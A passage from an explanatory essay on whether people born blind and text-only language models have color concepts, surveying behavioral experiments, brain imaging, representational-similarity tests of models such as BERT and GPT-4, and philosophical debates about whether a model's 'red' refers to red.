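A smaller study by the same researchers, *Why blueberries are blue* (2020), examined how people apply color words. Kim and Bedny described new objects that were one color outside and another inside, or one color by day and another by night. The 20 blind and 15 sighted participants chose the outside color and the daytime color as the object's color. If an object was for use at night, however, both groups chose its nighttime color. Sellars held that having the concept of green includes knowing about viewing conditions, and these blind participants seem to have known a good deal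 about them.

The other study, *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, tested sentences like "this mug is redder than that one". Both groups found the sentence most natural when both mugs were red, less natural when one was purple and least natural when one was blue. The difference between purple and blue affected the sighted participants' judgments more. Unlike the island task, this experiment depends on which colors are near red.

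More recently, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues found that blind and sighted adults also largely agree about how *many* colors things like fairy-tale books and instruction manuals are likely to have.

### Is red heavy?

People also associate colors with properties that have no obvious connection to them. For example, most sighted people say that red is heavier than yellow if they are forced to choose. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) asked which of the two colors is heavier. Their participants were 46 people who had become totally blind before the age of three and 46 sighted people of the same age, sex and education. None of the blind participants remembered seeing colors.

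The test statistics imply that 42 of the 46 sighted people chose red, as did 31 of the 46 blind people. Both results are well above chance, and the difference between them is statistically significant. The researchers conclude that language is enough to produce the association and that seeing colors may strengthen it. When asked whether a boulder is sour or sweet, blind people were at least as likely as sighted people to say sour, so the difference on color isn't just due to blind people being less willing to give the usual answer to an odd question. Still, the finding about color rests on one question with two possible answers.

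Saysani and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people to rate nine color words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and calm to angry. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, reanalyzed the ratings and found them very similar in the two groups. Both groups rated red as hot and aggressive, for example, and blue as cold. The blind participants agreed with one another less than the sighted ones did (.35 against .49, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement).

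Van Paridon and Lupyan could also partly predict both groups' ratings from how words are distributed in a large body of fiction. The useful clues were mostly indirect. Removing every sentence in which a color word appeared with a word like "cold" barely changed the predictions, but removing the sentences that contained a linking word, such as "ice" for blue and cold, made them noticeably worse. So a blind person could come to think of blue as cold just by hearing people talk about ice, without anyone telling her that blue is cold.

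At least one association doesn't seem to reach blind people this way. In *How the Blind Hear Colour*, Saysani (2019) asked people to match named colors to tones of different pitch. Blind participants made much the same choices as sighted ones, except that they did not distinguish red from green, which were also the hardest two colors to tell apart by inference alone. The result doesn't show that blind people confuse the two colors. Marmor's blind students knew that red and green are far apart on the color circle. But people don't talk about the pitch of green, so blind people could hardly learn it from them.

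The totally blind people interviewed in *Non-visual colour* had detailed knowledge of colors, as well as opinions and favorites. They cared about color because it helped them take part in a sighted world. But color was not very important in the personal lives of those who had never seen it, and they described it as more abstract than those who remembered it did.

### Words for seeing

Most of this work concerns color concepts. Fewer studies bear on concepts of seeing, which people need to think about color experiences. Even young blind children understand that someone can look without seeing.

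Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people to judge more than 2,000 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning. Some of the verbs described ways of looking, such as "peek", or ways of giving off light, such as "shimmer". The two groups judged these visual verbs very similarly. Other research suggests that blind adults, like sighted people, distinguish a flash from a glow by how bright the light is and whether it comes and goes.

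A person can draw these distinctions by thinking of seeing as a way of finding things out. Someone can know that peeking is brief and perhaps furtive, and that staring is neither, without knowing what it is like to see anything. Bedny and colleagues quote a remark by Shepard and Susan Chipman that judgments of similarity reveal nothing about the experience itself. Marmor's color circle likewise reveals nothing about the experience of seeing color.

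In a 2025 study, Speed and colleagues asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate how strongly people experience various things through sight, hearing, touch and other senses. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rating for sight was 4.09 among the blind participants and 4.36 among the sighted, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The blind participants gave higher ratings for touch, 3.35 against 2.74.

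The researchers changed the instructions to ask what *people* experience instead of what "you" experience, because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 to every question about seeing. So the study shows that blind people know what others use their eyes for. Chalmers grants Mary this relational knowledge before she leaves her room, and the study was not designed to detect anything beyond it.

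### Brain scans

In 2018, Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to see which parts of the brain became more active when 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people thought about words such as "red" and "justice". Young (2019) explains in *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* that the two words activated different regions in sighted people but the same region in blind people.

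In an interview published by the Harvard Gazette (2019) and Medical Xpress (2019), Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers, said that red is abstract to blind people in the way that virtue is abstract to the sighted. He said that blind people do know what red means, just as the rest of us know what justice means.

Wang and colleagues (2020) and Bottini and colleagues (2020) also studied color words in blind and sighted people. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the three studies as finding that blindness changed responses in a region on the underside of the brain that is normally involved in vision, while responses in the anterior temporal lobe, toward the front of the brain, were partly the same in both groups. The *Consensus Paper* interprets such findings to mean that everyone has nonsensory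 knowledge of color in the upper part of this lobe, and that sighted people also have sensory knowledge of color in the visual cortex.

Hauptman, Elli and colleagues scanned 21 blind and 22 sighted adults who were comparing other words connected with vision. Verbs such as "sparkle" produced a distinctive pattern of activity in the left temporal lobe in both groups, although sparkling can't be heard or felt.

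Researchers can't safely infer that two people have the same concept because their brains handle it in the same place, or different concepts because the places differ. Red and justice involve the same region in blind people, but no blind person thinks that justice is a color. The region may contain different patterns of activity for the two words, and researchers can sometimes train a computer program to tell such patterns apart. Its success shows that the brain treats the words differently, but not what either word is about.

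A difference in where the brain processes a concept is no better evidence of a difference in the concept's content. The visual cortex of people born blind responds to spoken language, so some regions of their brains have taken on new functions. But a person who processes sentences partly in the visual cortex may still understand them as everyone else does.

There is also some doubt about what activity in a sighted person's visual cortex contributes to understanding color words. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes that much of the evidence is only correlational. A sighted man who hears "red" may understand the word first and then picture something red. If so, the picture isn't part of his concept, and the blind woman's concept is not missing anything. To find out, researchers would have to disrupt activity in his visual cortex and see whether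 he became worse at understanding color words.

Causal and inferential-role theories don't require knowledge of red to be stored in any particular part of the brain. Causal theories depend on a link between the brain and red things, and a scan shows only the brain. Inferential-role theories depend on the inferences people draw, and people with differently organized brains could draw the same ones. The scans are more useful for explaining how blind people know so much about color. If sighted people also have nonsensory knowledge of color, then blind people who learn about color from conversation are acquiring knowledge that sighted people have too.

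### What each theory predicts

Locke's theory implies that people born blind have no idea of what color words stand for. If the theory also predicts that they will misuse these words or reason badly with them, the experiments are strong evidence against it. A follower of Locke could reply that the blind participants know only how colors relate to one another and to other things, and still lack the simple idea of red. But these experiments could not have tested that version of the theory.

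The experiments mattered more for inferentialists, because if blind people had reasoned incoherently about color, even weak inferentialism would have implied that they lack color concepts. They reasoned well, so inferentialists can't deny them the concepts on that ground. The results also seem to help inferentialists who answer the problem of holism by counting only a few central inferences toward having a concept, since blind and sighted people share the more general inferences about color and differ mainly over particular facts.

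However, the inferences that the two groups share most fully don't distinguish one color from another. Anyone who understood what a color is could have given the right answers about the island gems. The color circle is more specific, but there are still 18 ways to match Marmor's nine names to nine hues that keep all the neighbors right. As before, facts about tomatoes and grass would settle which way is correct, but blind people agree less on such facts. An inferentialist who counts only the most fully shared inferences can therefore say with some confidence that blind people have the concept of *color*. To say that they have the concept of *red*, he must also count some of the particular facts or rely on the rest of the community.

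Blind people's mistakes about the color of bananas aren't a problem for causal theorists, who don't require true beliefs about yellow things. The mistakes also seem to be the kind we would expect if other people act as the sustaining mechanism, because people seldom tell each other what color a banana is. As Hauptman, Keil and colleagues point out, most blind people do know that school buses are yellow, which they can only have learned by being told.

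None of the experiments tested the lawful link. To do that, a researcher would have to change the color of a cup and see whether a blind participant, with the help of a friend or a device, changed her belief about its color. She obviously would, which may be why nobody has run the experiment. Dretske's version of the theory also requires the right kind of learning. Marmor's students remembered getting advice about clothes, which suggests they may have learned in this way, because such advice is about the color of a particular shirt.

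Peacocke and Campbell, who tie the ordinary concept of red to visual experience, can also accept these results, since they never denied that a blind woman could learn a great deal about red. They might point to differences between sighted and blind people, such as sighted people's stronger feeling that red is heavy. But four of the 46 sighted people in that experiment thought yellow was heavier, and it would be absurd to say they had no concept of red.

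Block's two-factor theory fits the results fairly well, since it leads us to expect similar but not identical judgments. In a way, psychologists measure this similarity when they compare two groups' rankings, though Fodor and Lepore thought that was impossible. But the psychologists start by pairing one group's "red" with the other's because the words are the same, so the comparison could not convince someone who doubted that the two words express comparable concepts.

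Philosophers who disagree about whether blind people have the concept of red can accept all these findings. Peacocke would say that the participants reason well with another concept of the same color, and Simonelli would say that having the concept consists in reasoning well. More questions of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, even if blind and sighted participants answered all of them identically.

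Marmor remarks that if her early-blind students gained their sight, they couldn't point to the things that color words name. Even if surgery made this test possible and she turned out to be right, it wouldn't decide the matter, because Peacocke and Brandom would both have predicted that result. Suppose a student who had ranked all 36 pairs perfectly gained her sight and couldn't say which of two unlabeled patches was red. Peacocke would conclude that she had lacked the ordinary concept, and Brandom that she had yet to learn to apply it by looking.

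## Tests of color knowledge in language models trained on text

Marmor had to ask her blind students which color names were alike. Researchers can ask a language model the same question, and they can also examine the numbers it computes when it processes the word "red". Since 2021 several teams have used one of these methods and compared the results with how colors look to people.

### Comparing tables of distances

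A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises the vector in a series of steps called layers. Words that the model treats alike tend to have similar vectors. A researcher can measure how far apart the vectors for "red", "orange" and "green" are, or ask the model to rate how similar the colors are. Either method gives a table with a distance for each pair of colors.

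She then needs a second table of how different each pair of colors looks. It can come from people's ratings or from a perceptual color space, usually CIELAB. CIELAB gives each color coordinates for its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Its designers meant the distance between two colors to reflect how different they look.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that red is at (50, 60, 40), orange at (70, 40, 70) and green at (50, −50, 40). The distance between red and orange is √(20² + 20² + 30²), or about 41. Suppose also that a very small model has the vectors (4, 3) for "red", (3, 4) for "orange" and (0, 5) for "green". Researchers often measure the distance between two vectors by their directions, as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. For "red" and "orange" the cosine is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/(5 × 5) = .96, so the distance is .04.

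| Pair | Distance in color space | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 41 | .04 |
| Orange and green | 97 | .20 |
| Red and green | 110 | .40 |

Ranking the pairs by distance gives the same order in both columns. Comparing tables like this is called *representational similarity analysis*. One score for it, Kendall's tau, is based on comparing the rows two at a time to see whether the same row has the larger distance in both columns. Tau is the share of comparisons that match minus the share that don't, which here is 1. If the model had placed green further from orange than from red, one of the three comparisons would not have matched, and tau would have been 2/3 − 1/3, or .33.

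A perfect score on three colors is weak evidence of color knowledge, because one in six random orderings would achieve it. With 18 colors there are 153 pairs, so luck is a much less plausible explanation for a high score.

Another method is to fit a formula that converts the model's vectors into positions in color space, using some colors to fit it and others to test it. A vector may contain a thousand numbers, so a formula might fit almost anything. To guard against this, the researcher repeats the procedure with the colors shuffled and subtracts that result from the original one.

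### Tests from 2021 to 2024

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used both methods on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. They took the 18 color names that Americans used most often for 330 color samples and averaged the positions of the samples given each name. They then put the names into sentences and extracted each name's vector from the models.

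With sentences from the web, tau reached .26 for BERT and .25 for ELECTRA. A tau of .26 means the two tables agreed on about 63% of the comparisons, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. The formulas did better. With simple sentences in which only the color and the object varied, BERT's vectors accounted for 76 percentage points more of the variation in color position than when the colors were shuffled.

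However, a count of which words appear within three words of each color name scored .17 on tau and 71 points with a formula, so most of what the formulas captured was already in the counts. Larger BERT models generally matched color space better than smaller ones.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 could connect color words to a color space after seeing a few examples. They gave the models some color words with their positions in the space, then tested them on other words. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest generalized to some colors it had seen no example of. The test is a little like showing Nida-Rümelin's Marianna a few labeled splashes of paint and asking her to name the rest, except that the models received numbers.

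These tests mostly used ordinary color names. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, instead collected 953,522 colors with names that users of a website had chosen freely, such as "mathematically perfect purple". They tested three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The match between the models' representations and color space was low, and it fell further as the names became more subjective.

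The same models did surprisingly well at choosing comparatives. After about ten examples, a model had to fill the gap in sentences like "rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper", where the right answer was "darker". The models usually ranked the right word near the top of 81 possibilities, and they did about as well with fanciful names as with plain ones. They may have used information about the colors, or they may have favored comparatives that are common in general. For an inferentialist, this test is more relevant than a table of distances, because the inference from "red" and "pink" to "darker" is part of the role of "red", while two vectors can be close together without the model drawing any particular inference.

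In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023, final version 2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 14 colors, ten times for each pair. The average ratings correlated with human ratings at .89 for GPT-4 and above .6 for the other two models, and a map of GPT-4's ratings formed the color wheel.

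The human ratings came from a classic experiment, so they might have been in the models' training text. The researchers avoided this problem for musical pitch by collecting new ratings, and GPT-4's ratings correlated with these at .92. This makes memorization a less likely explanation for the color results too, but doesn't rule it out.

GPT-4 also named 330 colors in English and Russian. In Russian it separated light blue from dark blue, as Russian speakers do. But it overused "turquoise" in English, where this was its usual name for 46 of the colors and people's usual name for 15.

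### Colors as codes

In the ratings task, Marjieh and colleagues identified colors by *hex codes*, the six-character codes used in web design, rather than by words like "red". In #FF0000, the first two characters set red light to its maximum and the others set green and blue light to zero.

A model can learn how hex color codes relate to color words from text alone. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) explain in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations* that the code for a web page contains these color values alongside the page's ordinary text. They had GPT-4 rate how strongly each of 71 hex codes went with each of 70 concepts, such as "lion" and "justice". Its ratings correlated with people's at .67 on average, compared with .93 between two halves of the human group.

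But a hex code gives the model a measurement. It is more like the output of the blind speaker's color-reading device than like the word "red", because the model can tell that #FF0000 and #FF2000 are similar by comparing the characters. Success with hex codes therefore shows that a model can interpret numerical descriptions of colors, but it is weaker evidence about what the model has learned from how people use color words.

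### Matching colors without their names

All these comparisons assume that the model's "red" corresponds to the human "red". Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023). They hid the labels and had a computer search for the pairing of model colors with human colors that made the two tables of distances most alike. They used the labels only afterwards, to check whether the search had paired each color with itself.

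In the three-color example, dividing each column by its largest number gives distances of .37, .88 and 1 in color space and .10, .50 and 1 in the model. The squared differences between the columns add up to about .22 with the correct pairing and about .63 if we swap the model's red and green. The correct pairing has the lowest total of the six possible pairings because orange is closer to red than to green. If orange were equally far from both, the red-green swap would fit just as well.

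Kawakita and colleagues compared ratings of 93 colors by 426 people with normal color vision with ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also compared the human ratings with distances between the colors in CIELAB and in RGB, the system of red, green and blue values behind hex codes.

| Compared with people who have normal color vision | Correlation | Colors paired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .77 | 85 of 93 |
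| GPT-3.5 | .62 | 11 of 93 |
| CIELAB | .71 | 4 of 93 |
| RGB | .60 | 5 of 93 |
| People with red-green color blindness | .57 | 7 of 93 |

Chance alone would produce about one correct pairing. CIELAB correlated with human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 did but gave nearly useless pairings, so a high correlation does not guarantee accurate pairings. The low RGB score also suggests that GPT-4 was not just measuring the distance between codes. GPT-3.5 got few colors exactly right but tended to pair them with similar colors, so it generally did not pair reds with greens.

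The search for the best pairing can settle on one that is better than similar pairings but not the best overall, so the researchers ran it 500 times and kept the best result. This did not prove that the best pairing was unique. For GPT-4, however, the runs with the closest fit also tended to pair the most colors correctly, which is good evidence that the relations among 93 colors, unlike the order of four hues, are distinctive enough to identify most of them.

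### Newer models

Researchers can't examine the vectors inside GPT-4 because OpenAI hasn't released them. Two teams looked inside smaller, openly available models in 2026. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave hex codes to versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 3. The colors were disordered in the early layers. By the early-middle layers they formed a circle much like the human color wheel, which then weakened toward the final layers. Singh and Chopra caution that a similar arrangement isn't evidence of humanlike perception.

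*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used color descriptions in many languages instead of codes. Its text-only models were two versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the models' scores for matching CIELAB, where 1 would be a perfect match, peaked between .20 and .26 and fell to between .08 and .17 by the last layer.

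For three of the five models, the peak was in the word vectors, before any layer had processed them. Singh and Chopra's circle appeared only after several layers. The difference may be due to the prompts. A model starts with a vector for "red", but it has to compute which color a hex code stands for.

Models that score low on the whole table can still capture broad distinctions well. Loyola and colleagues used vectors from Mistral's sixth layer to tell warm colors from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. Descriptions with basic color words, like "bright red", matched color space three to four times as well as ones like "dull teal". The models' arrangements of colors in different languages agreed with each other (about .6 to .7 in the earliest vectors) much better than with CIELAB. The researchers conclude that the models had learned how people talk about color, and only partly how colors look.

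Color may be hard for these models in general. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that Xu and colleagues found that text-only models' ratings of words were closest to people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement.

### Which models learned only from text

GPT-4 produced the most impressive of these results, but it was trained on images as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and states that its training process was the same as GPT-4's. The model was first trained to predict the next word using a large collection of text and images. Some researchers call GPT-4 "text-only" because the version they used accepted only text, but its answers still aren't evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

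| Study | Models | Learned from | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA | Text | Color words |
| Patel and Pavlick | GPT-2, GPT-3 | Text | Color words and positions |
| Loyola and colleagues, 2023 | BERT, RoBERTa, T5 | Text | Color descriptions |
| Marjieh and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Text | Hex codes |
| Marjieh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Text and images | Hex codes |
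| Kawakita and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Text | Hex codes |
| Kawakita and colleagues | GPT-4 | Text and images | Hex codes |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | GPT-4 | Text and images | Hex codes and concepts |
| Singh and Chopra | Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen 3 | Text | Hex codes |
| Loyola and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 | Text | Color descriptions |

The images in GPT-4's training may not have mattered much. Marjieh and colleagues point out that GPT-4 improved on earlier models about as much for pitch and taste as for color, although images could hardly have taught it about pitch. Kawakita and colleagues got a slightly worse match when they showed GPT-4 patches of color instead of color codes. Abdou and colleagues found no major difference in two models trained on pictures or video as well as text. Still, nobody can isolate the effect of the images on GPT-4, so its results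 can't establish what a text-only model would do.

The evidence shows less if we count only text-only models and ordinary color words. Such models place similar colors near each other, especially when the names are basic, and can often tell which of two colors is darker, but the evidence doesn't show that they reproduce the human color space in detail.

### How many colors does a fairy-tale book have?

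Hauptman and colleagues tested whether models understand why things have the colors they do, which a color wheel doesn't show, by asking how *many* colors an object is likely to have. They used 60 artifacts in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colors help one object do its job but are useless or distracting on the other. For example, they paired a fairy-tale book with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers.

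Hauptman and colleagues questioned 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults. They divided the sighted adults into a group of 19 and a reference group of 40. They also asked GPT-4 the same questions. They describe GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, but OpenAI's statement about images seems to apply to the version they used, which was from June 2023.

Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all estimated more colors for objects that benefit from having many, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly. A separate group of sighted people had rated how helpful many colors would be to each object. Those ratings correlated about equally with the sighted participants' estimates (.84) and the blind participants' (.82).

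The next table shows how closely the estimates agreed. The middle column averages the correlations for individual participants over all the artifacts. The last column uses group averages and correlates the *differences* within pairs, such as how many more colors a fairy-tale book has than a manual.

| Comparison | All artifacts | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with the sighted reference group | .72 | .86 |
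| Blind people with sighted people | .59 | .51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | .50 | .60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | .50 | .23 |

Across all the artifacts, people, blind or sighted, agreed with one another more than with GPT-4. The differences within pairs are a finer test because the two objects in a pair have the same general shape. On these differences, GPT-4's answers correlated with those of blind people, but their correlation with those of sighted people was not statistically significant.

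One explanation is that sighted people remember particular objects. A sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colorful, whereas a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colors catch a child's attention. Blind people and GPT-4 can't draw on such memories, so they may make similar mistakes. But with only 30 pairs, a correlation of .23 is compatible with a true value from about −.1 to .5, so GPT-4 and sighted people may well agree to some extent. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. For instance, GPT-4's estimate for scrapbooking tape was far higher than blind or sighted participants' estimates.

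GPT-4's explanations sounded much like people's, but they are poor evidence of how the model produced its answers. For example, the explanation for its estimate about instruction manuals included the phrase "most I've seen".

### Stored statements, co-occurrence and causal models

A model could have answered correctly in this experiment in at least three ways. It might have stored statements from its training text, such as "fairy-tale books have colorful pictures." It might have learned that "fairy tale" and "colorful" appear in similar contexts. Or it might have inferred the answers from a causal model in which publishers use color to attract children.

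A large model could realistically have stored statements about the colors of things. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, which a person might never have heard. But stored statements are a poor explanation of the similarity results. Abdou and colleagues found that how often a color word appeared in statements of the form "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference to how well its vector matched color space. Words that described a wide variety of nouns matched better, and words that often appeared in fixed phrases like "Red Army" matched worse.

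Made-up words are another way to rule out the possibility that a model is repeating stored answers. Stanford University (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people and GPT-3.5 for the color of anger, the number three and the made-up word "gricker". No text could have stated the color of a gricker, and a causal model wouldn't help either, since there is no reason for grickers to be one color rather than another. GPT-3.5 did surprisingly well, though its answers differed from people's in important ways. According to AIhub's *Statistical or embodied* (2026), the researchers included painters and color-blind people to find out what can't be learned from the statistics of language.

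The best way to test a co-occurrence explanation is to change the text and train a new model on it, as van Paridon and Lupyan did when they removed sentences with linking words like "ice". In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) also traced color associations to such indirect links. A simple model trained on which words appear together in fiction predicted people's associations better than GPT-4 did. So a learner can connect red with heat without understanding why embers are red.

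A model's mistakes can also show that it relies on which words occur together. People have little reason to write that a banana is yellow, but they do mention green ones. Hauptman and colleagues report that some smaller language models call bananas green for this reason. Blind people often don't know the color of bananas either, but they don't seem to make this kind of mistake.

Neither these associations nor the color wheel requires a causal model. Nor do the fairy-tale books, because "fairy tale" and "colorful" no doubt share many neighbors. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has such a model. To find out, a researcher needs objects whose familiar associations would suggest the wrong answer. She might describe painkillers for a hospital where nurses tell six doses apart by color. The word "painkillers" is associated with one or two colors, but these nurses need at least six.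 She could then change only one detail, so that the nurses tell the doses apart by shape, and see whether GPT-4's estimate of the number of colors falls. The island task that Kim and colleagues gave to blind people is similar, since its objects were new to everyone.

Passing one such test wouldn't be conclusive, because a language model might have learned that the phrase "apart by color" goes with larger numbers. Passing many tests with different purposes and wording would be hard to explain unless the language model had something like a causal model. It would still have learned from which words occur together, but a causal model is one of the things it might build from that evidence.

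## Arguments over whether a text-only model means red by "red"

Suppose a text-only model, asked what color stop signs are, outputs "Stop signs are red." The sentence is true if it is about red, but researchers disagree about whether it is about anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a nontrivial sense.

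Whether the word "red" in a model's output refers to red is a separate question from whether the model has the concept. A printed page can contain a word that refers to red, even though the page has no concepts. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw a similar distinction and address only whether the words refer.

### From the stop sign to the sentence

A driver sees a stop sign and later writes online that she nearly missed a big red stop sign. Other people mention stop signs in novels and driving manuals. A company collects this text and trains a model to predict each next word. At first the model might give "red" a probability of .02 after "stop signs are". Whenever the next word in the text is "red", the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make that word a little more probable. Eventually "red" becomes the most probable answer when a user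 asks what color stop signs are.

So a causal route leads from the paint on the signs to the output. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that people often rely on such indirect routes too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because other people have told us about it.

The causal route from colors to the model's words also seems lawful, up to a point. If stop signs had always been blue, people would have written that they were blue, and the model would have output "blue". But repainting one sign after training would not change the output.

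This isn't really a failure, because "Stop signs are red" is still true when one of them is blue, and a sighted person in another town would keep saying it too. Repainting all the signs would be a harder test. Sighted people would see the change and blind people would soon hear about it, but the model would keep giving the old answer until somebody retrained it or mentioned the change in the conversation.

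*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu's 2026 reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, gives a similar example. Settlers take a language model to Mars, where going outside without a suit is deadly. Their use of "outside" soon changes, but the model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". A frog's fly detector stops firing when the fly is gone, whereas the model's states change with text about the world, not with the world itself.

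The example shows that the model's beliefs, if it has any, can go out of date. But a sailor who had spent five years on a desert island would also be wrong about the repainted signs, and he would still be thinking about red. The Mars example also leaves out the model's current causal link to colors through its users. If a user looks at the sign on her corner and types that it is red, the model's next output depends on the sign's color, because she would have typed "blue" if the sign had been blue. A blind woman who asks a friend what color a shirt is relies on the same kind of link.

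### Does the route meet the causal theorists' conditions?

Dretske holds that information passes along a chain only if every link preserves it. If we treated the honesty of most writers as a channel condition, a text-only model's output would carry the information that stop signs were red when people wrote about them.

But honest writers don't guarantee true output. Some smaller models give green as the color of bananas, and they could do so even if every sentence in their training text were true. The information about bananas is lost in training because what people find worth mentioning is a poor guide to what is usual.

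Dretske also requires that learning give some structure the function of carrying the information. When a model learns only to predict the next word, training corrects it for departing from the text, whether or not the text is true. If the text were full of false statements about stop signs, training would reward the model for repeating them. So the structure's function seems to be indicating which word comes next, not what color anything is.

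Fodor's conditions are also hard to meet, because he requires the right dependence to hold now, whatever the history. A trained model will continue "stop signs are" with "red" even if red things stop affecting anyone. Red things can still affect the model through users who see them and type "red", but this doesn't clearly help. If users began to type "red" about green things, the word would have the same effect on the model as before. The model's state therefore seems to depend on the word rather than the color, just as a sighted man's thought seemed to depend on a pattern in his retinas.

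The causal theorist can reply, as before, that many routes lead to the same state. A single state in a model might respond to "red", the Spanish "rojo", "the color of blood" and #FF0000. These strings have little in common except that people use them for red, so it would be odd to say that the state is about any one of them. A skeptic could answer that the state is about a pattern in how people write. Fodor's conditions don't seem to decide between these answers.

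### Training a model to be accurate

Coelho Mollo and Millière give a teleosemantic argument that some models represent things in the world. On their account, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected the state because it does so. They admit that predicting the next word is a task about language. But companies usually train a chatbot further, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question, partly by how truthful they are. A second program learns to predict these rankings, and the company then trains the model to give answers that this program scores highly.

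If truthful answers do better, the states that lead the model to say "red" rather than "blue" survive partly because stop signs are red. The model then has a standard that depends on the world, and it misrepresents the world when it fails to meet that standard.

In a 2026 summary of the argument's final version, Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough on its own. They find this most plausible in areas with strict rules. Some models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed states that track the position on the board. Talk about color follows much looser rules, so the case that a model means red by "red" depends mainly on the later training.

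Cojocariu objects that this training connects the model to the world only through the people who rank its answers. Raters compare each sentence with their own beliefs, so if they all believed that stop signs were blue, the model would learn to say so. By contrast, a child learning the word "hot" is corrected by getting burned.

The objection works less well for color words. A father who teaches his blind daughter "red" also compares what she says with his own beliefs, and she won't learn from her own experience that she is wrong about red the way she might learn from a burn that she is wrong about heat. If being corrected against other people's beliefs can't connect the model's word with red, it is hard to see how it could connect hers. Cojocariu could answer that the daughter learned many other words by encountering the things they refer to, and that "red" is connected to the world through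 those words. But then she differs from the model because she has other senses, not because of how she learned about color.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving the model a camera wouldn't automatically help. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. This model would link the word "red" with the look of red things. But like a text-only model, it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that having senses or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to represent things.

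Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands anything or has a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what their conclusion is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. On the causal theories, it would show that the model meets one necessary condition for having the concept of red. It may not show even that, since Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states might not match human concepts. The state we label "red" might track something like conspicuousness, if that were more useful for predicting text or pleasing raters.

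### Is a connection to red things necessary?

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a text-only model can't learn this relation because it receives only the form.

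They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on neighboring islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages. It has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller expected it to fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version of the story the castaways might never notice that the octopus is answering.

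If a castaway held up two fruits and asked which was red, the octopus couldn't answer. A blind woman couldn't answer without help either, so this failure alone can't show that someone means nothing by "red".

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. We understand "justice" although we can't point to it, and "aphid-sized accordion" although there aren't any. Something is a postage stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered, even if it is invisible or larger than a house. On this view, a model that has learned how stamps are connected to payment, letters and delivery has learned a good part of what "postage stamp" means.

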